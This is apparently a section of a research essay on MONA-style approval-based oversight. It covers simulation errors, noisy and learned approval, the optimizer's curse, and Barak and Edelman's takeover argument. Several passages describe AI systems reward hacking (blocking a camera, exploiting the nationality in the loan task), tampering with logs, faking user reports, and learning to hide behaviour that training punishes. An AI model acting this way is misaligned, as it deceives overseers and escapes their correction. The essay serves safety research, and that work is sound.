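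### How errors build up over many steps

Each step of a rollout starts from the simulated result of the previous step, so mistakes accumulate. If every step had an independent 1% chance of an error that makes the rest of the rollout useless, about 61% of rollouts would get through 50 steps without such an error, and 37% would get through 100.

Researchers have measured this build-up in world models, systems that predict how an environment will change after an action. In *PAN* (2025), every model tested lost consistency as sequences grew from one action to nine, and predicting a single step well did not guarantee stability over several. The rate of decline varied widely. *SmallWorlds* (2025) found that one world model's errors grew exponentially, while those of three others grew much more slowly, possibly because they gradually lost information about the starting point and fell back on general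 regularities. Losing that information can help in predicting the weather, but it may also erase the difference between the two actions the overseer wants to compare.

Simulators are most reliable where the rules are clear. *From Word to World* (2025) trained a language model to simulate three text-based environments and checked whether sequences of actions that worked in the simulation also worked in the real environment. The consistency scores were 96%, 91% and 92%. In open-ended environments, the simulation drifted from the real environment, but starting it from real observations reduced the drift considerably.

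Real observations are less useful to an overseer who judges a step in advance, because nothing after that step has happened yet. This also limits another common remedy. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes how developers avoid long chains of errors by branching many short rollouts from a longer sequence of states. Short rollouts are more accurate, but they do not show the overseer the distant effects that simulation was meant to reveal.

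Some of the error comes from limits that better tools can remove. In *R-WoM*, Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave relevant tutorials to language models that were simulating the use of a computer. This improved results by up to 23.4% on one set of tasks and 16.3% on another, particularly in longer simulations, so the models had lacked information that could be obtained. Better design can help too. In *Coupling Macro Dynamics and Micro States for Long-Horizon Social Simulation* (2026), existing methods for simulating public opinion and behaviour became less accurate when they ran past their usual length. The divergence between the simulated and real distributions was 0.31 with a new method, compared with 1.25 with an earlier one.

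For now, simulation is a more promising way to help overseers predict the behavior of software and other rule-governed systems further ahead than that of people. An overseer could reasonably trust a simulation of how a database will behave under heavy use, but should be much more careful with one of how customers will behave over a year.

### Showing possible futures without scoring them

The overseer could also look at a range of simulated futures and then set the approval reward by their own judgement, rather than use a formula to turn simulated results into reward. In some runs they might notice customers who pause and never return. They could then check how the dashboard counts such customers and lower the proposal's reward. The simulation would have shown them a consequence they had not thought of, and they would still base their approval on reasons they understand.

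This weakens the link between simulated outcomes and reward but does not remove it, because the proposal still affects the simulated futures, which influence the overseer. An overseer who approves whatever leads to pleasant futures, without knowing why, gives the agent much the same incentive as a formula would. In the loan task, an overseer who saw a frozen model make one correct decision after another might well have approved the summaries.

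It might help to use a stricter rule, under which the overseer lowers approval for any problem the simulation reveals but raises it only for reasons they can check without the simulated result. Unexplained success in the simulation would then not raise approval, although the agent could still gain by keeping problems out of the simulation. The overseer could instead study simulations of typical price changes before the agent proposes any. The agent's wording could not influence those simulations, but the overseer would learn less about the particular proposal.

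Either way, the overseer would need a realistic range of futures. If the simulated people all resembled a cheerful average customer, the range would be too narrow and the overseer would be too confident. *SocioVerse2* describes a simulated society that can branch into alternative futures, but cautions that differences between the branches hold only under the model's assumptions and that claims about real effects need outside evidence.

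Nobody seems to have tested whether simulated futures that overseers see but don't score keep the benefit and avoid the harm. Farquhar and colleagues leave the comparison of different kinds of approval to future work, and Heath lists approval from simulated rollouts as a next step for the gridworld. Liang and colleagues came closest, but they trained the chatbot on ratings of the simulated outcomes. The loan task would suit a first test. Overseers would see several simulated decisions for each summary and then rate the summary without scoring the decisions. After training, researchers would swap the nationalities again. If the agent's score still changed, the simulated futures would have reintroduced the hack even though nobody had scored them.

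## How errors in foresight change what the agent learns

AI forecasts and simulations may help an overseer see further ahead, but the approval based on them will still contain errors. How much of this longer horizon the overseer can use depends on how those errors affect what the agent learns. Some errors only make the agent less efficient, while others teach it to prefer actions that are worse than they look.

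### Adding noise to perfect approval

Farquhar and colleagues studied the effect of errors in foresight in the gridworld where an agent can block a camera and push two boxes into a hole instead of one. They added normally distributed noise with a mean of zero to the agent's otherwise perfect approval reward, using a larger standard deviation to represent an overseer with poorer foresight.

The MONA agent did the intended task more consistently when foresight was better. With noisier approval, the agent performed well only if the team lengthened the optimization horizon, which brought the horizon closer to the length at which agents learn to block the camera. Even with large errors, the team could find a horizon at which the agent performed well without hacking.

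The size of the rewards helps explain why noise does so much damage at short horizons. The agent earns one point for a box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each move, so a good move and a slightly wasteful one may differ in value by only 0.01 or 0.02. Errors with a standard deviation of 0.9, one of the levels the team tried, hide such differences. With a longer horizon, the agent can also learn from the point it earns for the box, which doesn't depend on the overseer's foresight.

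Very poor approval can be less safe than none. The agent hacked more when approval had errors of 0.9 than when it received no approval reward. Perhaps the errors gave too much approval to some states on the way to the hack, and a longer horizon let the agent plan a route through them. If this result holds more widely, an overseer who cannot rank actions by their effects in three years should leave those effects out of the approval rather than guess.

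The random errors in this experiment were probably easier to cope with than real ones, because they were unrelated to whether a state was part of a hack. Real overseers may overrate a hack because it looks like good work. But incomplete approval can still be useful. MONA worked in the two-step language-model tasks even though approval covered only part of what mattered.

### Trading foresight against the optimization horizon

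Farquhar and colleagues describe a family of methods between MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning, which they call $M$-step myopia. With the steps numbered so that $M = 1$ gives MONA, the training objective at step $i$ is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\, r^{I}_i + \gamma\, r^{I}_{i+1} + \cdots + \gamma^{M-1} r^{I}_{i+M-1} + r^{A}_{i+M-1} \,\right]$$

The agent learns to maximise its immediate rewards over the next $M$ steps plus the overseer's approval of the last step. The overseer has to predict only what happens after that step.

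Three quantities can therefore substitute for one another. Suppose an action pays off after a delay $D$, each step lasts a time $s$, and the overseer's foresight horizon is $T$. Training covers the first $Ms$ of the delay and the overseer has to cover the rest, so $Ms + T$ must be at least $D$. If the quickest hack takes a time $K$, then $Ms$ should also be shorter than $K$. Together, these conditions give

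$$D - T \le Ms < K$$

Suppose an agent runs a marketing campaign in weekly steps. Its work pays off after 12 weeks, the overseer can see eight weeks ahead, and the quickest hack takes six weeks. An optimization horizon of four or five steps would work. If the overseer could see only five weeks ahead, the optimization horizon would have to be at least seven steps, which is long enough for the agent to learn the hack. If AI forecasts extended the overseer's foresight to 11 weeks, an optimization horizon of one step would be enough. In this simple model, each extra week of reliable foresight lets the designers shorten the optimization horizon by a week.

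Making steps longer has much the same effect as increasing $M$. One four-week step covers as much time as four weekly steps, but the overseer must judge all four weeks of work at once, and a hack that fits within them becomes a single-step hack, which MONA does not prevent. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping each step safely smaller than the agent would need to do unacceptable harm. A weak agent's steps could be long, but a strongly superhuman agent's might have to be very short, and nobody knows how short.

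The upper limit, $K$, is also unknown in practice. In a modified gridworld with four partly transparent boxes, the team varied how many boxes the agent needed to block the camera, from one to three. The more boxes it needed, the longer the optimization horizon could be before hacking appeared. Designers of real systems won't know how complicated the easiest hack is, so they will have to estimate $K$ conservatively.

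The inequality is only a rough guide. Foresight fades gradually instead of stopping at $T$, and with $M$ greater than one, rewards beyond the optimization horizon still have some influence. With a horizon of two steps, for example, the agent takes account of the reward at step 2 when it chooses at step 1. That reward depends on the agent's action at step 2, which training has shaped using the reward at step 3. Farquhar and colleagues think this indirect influence is probably less dangerous than optimizing for distant rewards directly, but they find its effects hard to predict.

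A longer optimization horizon doesn't always improve performance. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead happens to take the best path and scores 91 points, while an agent that looks two steps ahead takes another path and scores −91. An agent can also find a hack longer than its horizon by accident, if the steps that prepare for it happen to earn high rewards. Farquhar and colleagues consider such accidents much less dangerous than training that searches for long hacks, but because accidents can happen, they can't prove that a given horizon is safe.

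### Correcting mistakes as they appear

An overseer who judges each step afresh can often manage with less foresight than the whole task seems to require. Rohin Shah, one of MONA's inventors, gives the example of an agent booking a table at a restaurant. A careless overseer might approve a click on the "Menu" link. At the next step, the overseer sees that the agent is on the wrong page and should approve going back. The overseer also sees what the agent has already tried, so they should not immediately repeat the mistake, and the agent can go on to click "Book". Shah expects the resulting agent to be somewhat inefficient but not useless.

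Being able to undo mistakes can help a lot. Suppose a task needs ten correct clicks and the agent has a 10% chance of choosing wrongly each time. If a single wrong click ruined the task, the agent would succeed only 35% of the time. If it could always go back and try again, it would eventually finish, taking about 12.2 clicks on average. The overseer then needs to look ahead only to the point where a mistake would be visible and still easy to undo, rather than to the end of the booking.

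Shah also recommends letting the overseer see the literal immediate result of an action, such as the page that loads after a click, since this seems safe and would prevent many careless errors. He would have the overseer judge whole steps, each of which could contain perhaps 100 small actions, rather than every click. This reduces the overseer's work, but the overseer discovers a wrong click only after the agent has made many more.

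Going back does not teach the agent to avoid the first mistake. Under MONA, the click on "Menu" keeps the approval it received, and the reward for going back applies only to that later step. If the overseer consistently approved the click, the agent would learn to visit the menu before every booking. To prevent this, the overseer has to judge the click differently next time.

Step-by-step correction fails when a mistake cannot be undone. If the booking requires a non-refundable deposit, the overseer must judge it correctly before the agent pays. If the agent deletes the only copy of a file or emails a confidential document to the wrong person, the overseer has nothing useful to approve at the next step. The overseer must foresee all the serious consequences of such actions, even if the rest of the task requires very little foresight.

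Correction also does little when effects appear slowly. Suppose an agent changes a subscription price every week, but customers take three months to cancel. The overseer could approve about 13 price changes before seeing the first result, and by then it might be hard to tell which change made customers leave. Some mistakes never become visible, such as counting paused customers as paying on a dashboard. AI forecasts are therefore most valuable for steps that are hard to undo or slow to show their effects, which are also the steps on which a forecaster gets the least feedback.

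### What a learned overseer achieved

Perfect approval with added noise is still an artificial substitute for an overseer who has to learn what makes an action good. Heath's gridworld runs with learned approval come closer, but even in the best of them the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

The learned approval may have been too weak for the agent to learn anything from it. The classifiers that supplied it were simple logistic models, and the best run used a dataset of only 512 samples. The agent's training was equivalent to about 30 full-length attempts at the task. Its average true return was −0.363. An agent that used all 50 moves without getting a box into the hole would score −0.5, so this agent probably spent most of its attempts wandering until it ran out of moves.

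Heath also varied the optimization horizon, the amount of data for the classifiers, how their probabilities were calibrated, and the length of training, from 768 to 3,072 steps. None of the agents trained with learned approval in these runs hacked heavily. But most settings had only one run, so chance may explain some of the differences between them.

Heath thinks that with more training, the agent might learn the intended behaviour or might discover a hack that the classifiers overrate. Comparing learned and exact approval with the same small amount of training would help separate the effect of a poor overseer from that of too little training. If the agent also did badly under exact approval, we could learn almost nothing from the 11.9% about how good learned foresight has to be.

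### Why training finds the actions an overseer overrates

Longer training may expose errors in an overseer's forecasts that an ordinary test would miss. The organisers of a forecasting tournament choose questions without regard to the forecaster's mistakes, but an agent in training tries many actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn the most approval. An action may earn high approval because it is good or because the overseer overrates it, so the agent comes to favour actions that the overseer overrates more than usual.

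*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in business decisions. Someone who chooses the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment on average, even if the estimates are unbiased.

Suppose an agent can choose among 100 actions, each worth 50 points. The overseer's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. The errors average zero, so the overseer would look unbiased in a test on randomly chosen actions. But training favours the action with the highest estimate. According to *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, the largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The overseer therefore rates the winning action at about 62.5 points on average, about 12.5 more than it is worth.

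Searching through more actions makes this worse, but only slowly. The overseer would overrate the winner by an average of 7.7 points with ten actions, 13.7 with 200, and about 32 with ten billion.

In this example the mistake costs nothing, because every action is equally good. It starts to matter when the actions differ in value, but larger differences also make the best action easier to identify. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*, give figures for a choice among three options. If all three have the same value, the decision-maker overrates the chosen one by 0.85 standard deviations of the error. If each option is better than the next by one standard deviation, this falls to 0.54, and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. With gaps of three standard deviations, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. (The original paper had put the overrating much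 too low for intermediate gaps, at 0.22 instead of 0.54 for a gap of one.)

Selection is therefore most misleading when the real differences between actions are small compared with the overseer's errors, as they are near the foresight horizon. An overseer who can judge slightly better than chance which of two random actions will turn out better after two years may not be able to use all of that foresight in training.

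Rare, large errors are more dangerous than the normal distribution suggests. Suppose one action in a thousand exploits a blind spot that adds 50 points to the action's rating. On random actions, the overseer's typical error (root mean square) would rise only from 5 points to 5.2. A test of 100 random actions would miss the blind spot about 90% of the time. But an agent that tried 10,000 actions would find about ten that exploit it, and training would favour them over almost everything else. A persuasive explanation that makes a poor action look good could have the same effect.

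There is some evidence that learned rewards fail in this way. Heath cites earlier research in which a system's performance by a trusted standard improved at first, then declined as training optimized a learned reward more strongly. An overseer would need to watch for the same pattern, since measured approval can keep rising after the agent's work has started to get worse.

However, an agent can learn to exploit an overseer's error only if it tries the action the overseer misjudges. In one run of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so the agent earned more for mentioning nationality. The ordinarily trained agent still didn't mention it openly, probably because the model already tended to avoid doing so. A cautious agent may never discover many of its overseer's errors, but overseers can't rely on this caution if they want the agent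 to find new ways of working.

### When AI assistance helps

AI assistance reduces this problem if it makes the overseer's errors smaller. Suppose the true values of the 100 actions now vary, with a standard deviation of $\tau$, and the overseer's independent errors have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If both are normally distributed, the action with the highest rating exceeds the average action in true value by

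$$2.51\,\frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}$$

and the overseer overrates it by

$$2.51\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}$$

The table uses an average value of 50 and a $\tau$ of 5. Each adviser's errors also have a standard deviation of 5, and the overseer bases approval on the average of the advisers' ratings.

| Source of the ratings | Error of the average | True value of the chosen action | Amount overrated |
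|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 5.0 | 58.9 | 8.9 |
| Four advisers with independent errors | 2.5 | 61.2 | 2.8 |
| Four advisers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 | 4.0 | 59.8 | 6.1 |
| Four advisers with identical errors | 5.0 | 58.9 | 8.9 |
| A perfect adviser | 0.0 | 62.5 | 0.0 |

Four independent advisers provide nearly two-thirds of the improvement that a perfect adviser would, while four copies that always make the same mistakes provide none. Errors that vary at random each time an overseer judges the same action do less harm, because training averages over many judgements. If each of the 100 equally good actions received 100 separate judgements with fresh errors, the overseer would overrate the top-rated action by only about 1.25 points. A tired human's lapses may average out, but an AI adviser that misunderstands how customers behave will probably make the same mistake every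 time.

The overseer can also adjust for uncertainty. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which moves each estimate towards the expected value of a typical option and moves less reliable estimates further. Suppose typical actions are worth 50 points, with a standard deviation of 5. Action A is rated 60 with a standard error of 5, and action B is rated 64 with a standard error of 15. The correction keeps half of A's 10-point lead over the typical action but only a tenth of B's 14-point lead. A ends up with 55 points and B with 51.4, so the agent learns to prefer A.

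If all the estimates were equally unreliable, the correction would lower the high ratings without changing their order, and the agent would learn to prefer the same action as before. The correction therefore helps only if the overseer's advisers know which of their forecasts are least reliable. It also penalises unfamiliar actions, including excellent ones, and it cannot correct errors that nobody has allowed for.

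Errors that the agent and the adviser share are a more serious problem. Suppose the agent considers 100 equally good actions and proposes the one it rates highest. If its errors have a standard deviation of 5, it will overrate the proposal by about 12.5 points on average. An adviser whose errors are independent of the agent's will on average rate the proposal correctly and expose the overestimate. If the adviser's errors are the same size but have a correlation of $\rho$ with the agent's, the adviser will on average overrate the proposal by $12.5\rho$ points. That is 7.5 points with a correlation of 0.6, and the full 12.5 points if the adviser is a copy of the agent.

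A test on randomly chosen actions would not distinguish these advisers, because each has a typical error of 5 points. What the agent learns depends on how they judge the actions it is likely to propose. If the agent and the adviser learned from similar data, both might predict that customers who pause a subscription usually come back. The agent would then propose pauses because of that prediction, and the adviser would approve them for the same reason.

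No published experiment seems to have measured how often an agent and its adviser make the same mistakes. Using different models, or human specialists with access to different evidence, should reduce the overlap, but different models can still share misconceptions.

The adviser's errors may also become less independent of the agent's during training. Even if their errors are entirely different at first, the adviser will overrate some actions, and the agent will learn to prefer those actions if they earn more approval. To detect this, an overseer could ask specialists to judge a sample of the agent's actions from early and late in training. If the adviser's ratings have risen much more than the specialists', the agent has probably learned to exploit the adviser's errors. The specialists' judgements should not affect the reward, because the agent could then learn to exploit their errors too.

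## The argument that long-range planning gains little in an unpredictable world

An overseer's limited foresight matters less if nobody else can see much further. In that case, a company that trains its agent on the overseer's approval may be at little disadvantage against a rival whose agent plans years ahead.

Barak and Edelman (2022) make a broader version of this argument in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*, an essay on whether AI systems could take control of the world from people. The essay does not discuss approval-based supervision, but the people it describes plan with the help of AI tools, which puts them in much the same position as an AI-assisted overseer.

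### The argument and its premises

Barak and Edelman call a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits. Examples are winning a game of chess, designing a cheap bridge that carries a given load, and choosing shares to maximise next week's return. A long-term goal, such as maximising a company's value over the next decade, needs a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until someone has tried it.

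They accept that AI systems with long-term goals may exist. What they doubt is that such systems would leave everyone else far behind. The argument has three main premises:

1. The further ahead a decision reaches, the less anyone gains from processing more information, because the world becomes too unpredictable.
2. AI's main advantage over people is that it can process large amounts of information quickly.
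3. AI systems with only short-term goals can be very powerful, and people will be able to use them.

If all three are true, people with short-term AI should be able to compete with an AI that has long-term goals. Their AI would be just as capable at short-range work, and the long-term AI's extra intelligence over humans would gain it little at long range.

To support the third premise, Barak and Edelman note that developers already train powerful systems on short-term objectives, such as predicting the next word of a text. They add that checking an answer is usually easier than finding it, just as undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics even though it took many generations of scientists to discover.

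A cartoon graph illustrates the argument's first premise. As the horizon lengthens, events become less predictable, and predicting them as well as possible takes more skill. Beyond some horizon, even the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb, so only modest skill is needed. Philip Tetlock similarly advises forecasters to spend their effort on questions that are neither easy enough for a rule of thumb nor too hard for any method.

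The falling part of the graph needs a correction. Finding the best rule of thumb can itself take a lot of skill, as AI Impacts points out in *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), but the benefit of adding more intelligence declines at long range.

That benefit can also last a long time. In Tetlock's study, specialists on nuclear proliferation still had a lead when forecasting 25 years ahead, while specialists on border changes had none even at five years. The graph may have the right shape for many subjects, but extra skill seems to stop helping after days in some and decades in others.

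### The AI adviser and the AI CEO

Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one led by a human chief executive with AI advisers and engineers, and the other run entirely by AI.

An AI adviser can simulate the effects of a decision and make suggestions, but a person decides. The adviser has to explain how the decision would improve something that people can understand and measure. It might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share. In the discussion under Barak and Edelman's essay, Barak gives the example of an Amazon engineer who says that new code will reduce a website's delays by a certain amount. Managers can check this claim even if they cannot follow the code.

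An AI CEO would instead choose a whole strategy, which might have no short explanation and might pay off only if the firm followed it to the end. Barak and Edelman compare this to sacrificing a queen in chess because every possible reply has a good answer. The only full explanation for the sacrifice may be an enormous tree of moves. With a strategy like that, the firm would have to trust the AI blindly.

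MONA could easily use the adviser, but it could not train an agent to follow the CEO's strategy if the overseer saw no reason to approve the early steps. Barak and Edelman think a firm would lose little by giving up such strategies, because long chains of moves and countermoves are much less useful in an unpredictable world than in chess.

Their footnote about chess is less encouraging for the human executive. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of people and chess programs consistently beat programs playing alone. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since DeepMind's AlphaZero made chess programs much stronger, presumably because the human partner would no longer add anything.

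One commenter raised the further problem that a chief executive can read perhaps 1,000 pages of reports a day, already heavily condensed by other people. By the commenter's rough estimate, an AI running Amazon could take in about 30 million times as much information, and it might notice patterns that no summary would preserve. The executive could ask short-term AI systems to analyse it all, but if their analysis settled every important choice, those systems would in effect be running the firm.

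An agent trained with approval does not clearly belong to either side of this competition. In reply to another comment, one of the essay's two writers considered an agent whose reward depends on the predicted long-term consequences of its actions rather than the actual ones, which is essentially approval-based supervision. The writer called it a possible middle ground between short-term and long-term AI, though closer to long-term.

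### What the Swedish test scores show

Barak and Edelman argue that leaders gain less than other professionals from processing information. As evidence, they quote a study by Dal Bó and colleagues of Swedish men who had taken cognitive tests for the army. The first five rows of the table list the jobs that the essay treats as requiring longer-range decisions.

| Occupation | Cognitive score | Standard deviations above average | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
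|---|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| CEOs, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| CEOs, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| CEOs, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 | 513 |

Barak and Edelman argue that if this kind of ability were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of the population, about three standard deviations above average. Even the heads of the largest companies are well below that level, and they score lower than doctors despite earning three times as much.

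Among the CEOs, however, scores rise with company size, which points the other way, since running a larger company presumably involves more people and longer-range decisions. The essay's division of occupations is also debatable, since scientists may follow research programmes for decades. One reader gave the example of the mathematician Richard Hamilton, who outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before anyone knew whether it would work. Grigori Perelman later turned the outline into a proof.

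A more basic problem is that companies choose leaders for many qualities at once. Suppose twelve independent, normally distributed traits matter equally, and the people who become CEOs are three standard deviations above average on the total. Their average on each trait is then only

$$\frac{3}{\sqrt{12}} \approx 0.87$$

standard deviations above the mean, almost exactly the figure for the heads of large companies. Yet in this example more cognitive ability always makes someone a better CEO. An AI that was ten standard deviations above average in that ability and average in the other eleven traits would have a total score of 2.9, about as good as the human CEOs. Nobody knows whether the benefits continue that far beyond the human range, but data on people cannot rule it out.

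Edelman later agreed that the point about CEOs might be the weakest in the essay, and said good evidence on how intelligence affects long-range planning was very hard to find. He added that AI assistance might substitute for higher intelligence even if smarter CEOs did perform better. The Swedish scores give the first premise very little support either way.

### Ceilings that no intelligence can pass

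Physics gives a stronger reason to expect limits. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) consider a mind with unlimited memory and computing power that still has to obey physical laws. They argue that people might be close to its level at a task either because the task is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like noughts and crosses, or because it is so hard that neither can do it well, like predicting a pinball's path after a dozen bounces.

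Predictions of a chaotic system always contain some error because instruments have limited precision, theories are approximate, computers round numbers, and outside forces disturb the system. Better tools can reduce some of these errors, but thermal noise and quantum effects remain. Heninger and Johnson conclude that certain predictions can't be improved beyond a limit, however intelligent the predictor is.

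The ceiling may apply to a particular event but not to averages. AI Impacts estimates that chaos in the brain's neurons usually amplifies errors in less than a second. Where a customer's behaviour depends on this chaos, even a nearly perfect copy of their brain would soon behave differently. A forecaster might still be able to predict what share of customers will cancel. But Heninger and Johnson warn that in some chaotic systems the averages also change unpredictably.

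Such limits are much harder to prove for companies, markets or whole societies than for a pinball machine. AI Impacts accepts that the limits exist but thinks people with narrow AI tools probably could not compete effectively with a superintelligent AI. In its view, people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable, and intelligence can give some advantage even where chaos exists.

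Chaos alone is also not enough to show that AI could add little to long-range planning. The world was just as chaotic before people had vaccines or weather satellites, and they still learned to plan much better. Someone making this argument would have to show that people have already found most of the useful regularities in the world.

### Planning without predicting

A limit on how well an agent can predict does not always limit what it can achieve, because it can often choose plans that work whatever happens. A farmer who cannot predict next summer's rain can build a reservoir, and a company that cannot predict demand can rent extra computers only when it needs them.

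An agent can also correct errors before they grow. Suppose an error becomes five times larger at every step. If the agent commits to its whole plan at the start, the error is multiplied by about 244 million over twelve steps. If the agent instead measures the error after every step and corrects everything it can detect, the error never exceeds five times the largest error its instruments can miss, however long the task lasts. The corrections have to be strong enough to cancel the detected error, but the agent never needs to see more than one step ahead.

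Chaos research has produced methods of control, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Cloud seeding gives people some control over the weather, though AI Impacts notes that they would have to adjust their efforts every day as new uncertainties grew. It adds that people's behaviour may also be controllable even where it is not predictable.

A single change can sometimes make the future more predictable. An upside-down pendulum normally falls over, but rapidly shaking its pivot up and down can keep it upright. AI Impacts thinks any intelligent planner has a reason to reduce chaos, and cites the political scientist James C. Scott's observation that planned forests, farms and cities tend to be simpler than ones that grow without a plan. An AI agent that could not predict when subscribers would leave might propose two-year contracts. Revenue would become easier to predict, but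 perhaps only because unhappy customers could not cancel.

These replies show that an agent may be able to influence events it cannot predict. But control usually requires the agent to keep observing and intervening, and rivals may work against it, so the replies do not show that an AI could carry out an elaborate secret plan over many years.

### Growth and slow processes

The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected to the use of chaos theory in Barak and Edelman's essay. Many chaotic systems move within fixed bounds and their averages eventually stabilize, so a small change today has no predictable effect in the long run. But wealth and technology can keep accumulating. They must have some physical limit, but Kosoy argues that humanity is far from reaching it, which leaves plenty of room for better planning.

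Suppose two companies start at the same size and have independent, random growth each year, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points on a logarithmic scale. The better-managed one grows 5 points faster on average. After $t$ years, its expected lead is proportional to $t$, but the random differences between the companies typically grow only with $\sqrt{t}$. The better company therefore has a 57% chance of being ahead after one year, 81% after 25 years and 96% after 100. The advantage of better management becomes easier to see over time, even though each company's exact size becomes harder to predict.

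Barak replied that the growth and the noise can be treated separately. In his view, a simple rule describes the long-run trend well enough, and noise upsets complicated rules more easily. Kosoy did not find this convincing without a more rigorous argument. Even if Barak is right, long-range planning can give a large advantage, because someone has to find out which actions improve the trend. However, a human overseer may be able to recognise many of those actions if they also improve growth over the next year.

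Another commenter argued that an AI would not need superhuman foresight to become dangerous. An AI with a harmful long-term goal could accumulate money and influence, which are useful for almost any purpose, and wait for an opportunity. Barak and Edelman replied that people with short-term AI could do the same, so society would need similar protections against both.

Kosoy also pointed out that events happen on many timescales at once. A planner can start with slow processes and work back to the faster ones that influence them. A fruit grower can use the climate to choose which trees to plant, even though nobody can say whether it will rain on a particular day ten years from now. Similarly, a software company may be able to foresee that a technology it relies on will become obsolete, even if it doesn't know which customers will leave next month.

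Some slow trends are obvious to everyone, so they give a clever planner no special advantage. Others take skill to find, as the proliferation specialists' results suggest. An AI adviser that identified these trends could give an overseer a lot of useful foresight, even if it couldn't predict day-to-day events.

### How short-term training could lead to long-term goals

Paul Christiano, who had proposed approval-directed agents in 2014, wrote a long critical reply. He agreed that short, well-defined decisions would probably be AI's greatest strength, but he thought developers might create systems with long-term goals even if they had no use for long-range planning.

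A company that wants an AI to write good code can evaluate the code without running it, with the AI explaining its decisions, or run the code and reward the AI for what users report in the first hour. Christiano expects the results of running the code to be more useful as the AI becomes more skilled and people find its decisions harder to judge. But these rewards also encourage the AI to tamper with the measurements, for example by changing logs or faking user reports.

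The company might discover the tampering a month later by talking to its users. It could then train the AI on those incidents as examples of bad behaviour. The AI might learn not to tamper, or it might learn only to avoid tampering that people would notice within a month. In the second case, the training has given the AI an incentive to account for what happens a month later, although the original task lasted an hour. Each time the company discovers a longer-lasting deception and trains against it, the horizon may lengthen again.

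Christiano put the chance of a significant problem of this kind at about 40%, which he called a wild guess. Edelman doubted that companies would ignore tampering that was likely to damage their business. Christiano replied that a company could often fix the visible problem quickly with more training, and that competition might encourage it to do so even if the training only taught the AI to hide its behaviour better.

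This objection does not depend on whether long-range plans work well. A company that used MONA could respond more safely by telling the overseer what it had discovered and letting them judge similar code differently in future. But if the company kept retraining its AI advisers on the agent's results, some pressure to hide those results could return.

One commenter suggested that researchers choose a task with a long horizon and try to solve it using only systems trained over a shorter one. The commenter feared that developers might otherwise train over whatever horizon was easiest at the time, and that this horizon could keep growing. MONA is an attempt to do what the commenter suggested.

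### What has changed since 2022

Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning had achieved very limited success outside games and other simple settings. This is no longer true, as developers now use it to train language models to reason, write code and use software tools over many steps.

In the discussion, Barak also predicted that developers would break long tasks into parts, each with its own measure of progress. For example, he did not expect anyone to train a car to drive from New York to Los Angeles by rewarding it only if it arrived. Many AI agents now learn partly from the final result of a long task, though they start from a model trained to predict text. Delayed rewards still make training harder, but they have not stopped developers from training on long-term objectives.

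The essay also described AI as not yet able to replace human software engineers. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (Kirgis, 2026) begins a review of this progress with measurements by the research organisation METR of the longest software tasks that models can complete 80% of the time. Barak and Edelman had expected AI to surpass people in software engineering within a few decades, so this progress partly supports their view. A day's programming is also very different from a ten-year business strategy.

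Their doubts about AI's powers of persuasion now look weaker. They compared the problem to persuading a dog to give up a bone, but AI systems have since changed people's opinions more than expert human persuaders did. There is also more evidence that AI can help with strategy, and the Kickstarter experiment suggests that a human CEO with an excellent AI adviser might do worse than the adviser alone.

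The premise about unpredictability concerns the world rather than a particular kind of AI, so it does not depend on any of these developments. Nobody seems to have tested it by having two firms like those in the essay compete for several years.

### What unpredictability does for an assisted overseer

Intrinsic limits apply to the overseer and to an agent with long-term goals alike, so they can narrow the gap between them even if no tool extends the overseer's horizon. Suppose both have to predict an outcome $Y$ at the same time, and the overseer uses the baseline forecast whenever they cannot improve on it. At lead time $h$, the overseer's expected loss $L_O$ and the agent's $L_A$ then satisfy

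$$L_O(h) - L_A(h) \le H(Y) - H(Y \mid \mathcal{I}^{*})$$

The right-hand side is the advantage that a perfect reasoner with every obtainable fact would have over the baseline, and the agent's advantage cannot be larger.

Suppose half of all projects succeed, and a perfect reasoner could predict which ones with 90% reliability a month ahead but only 55% reliability three years ahead. The agent's greatest possible advantage falls from about 0.37 at one month to 0.005 at three years. Although the overseer's foresight has not improved, the agent has almost nothing to exploit in a three-year forecast.

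This helps the overseer only if the limit on prediction is intrinsic. If the overseer lacks facts that the agent has, the agent may be able to predict much further ahead. For example, an agent trained on outcomes may have learned from thousands of finished tasks, while the overseer has seen only a few. When both have the same information, they differ only in reasoning, and good AI advice might remove much of that difference. A company that wants a fair comparison should therefore give the overseer's advisers the same records that the outcome-trained agent learns from.

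The argument also requires that the agent gain nothing from adapting as events unfold. The formula compares forecasts made at one moment, but an agent that keeps observing will learn things nobody could have known at the start. Suppose a company can launch one of two products, each with an independent 50% chance of success. If it must choose now, it succeeds half the time. If it can cheaply test both and keep one that works, it succeeds 75% of the time, even though neither result was predictable.

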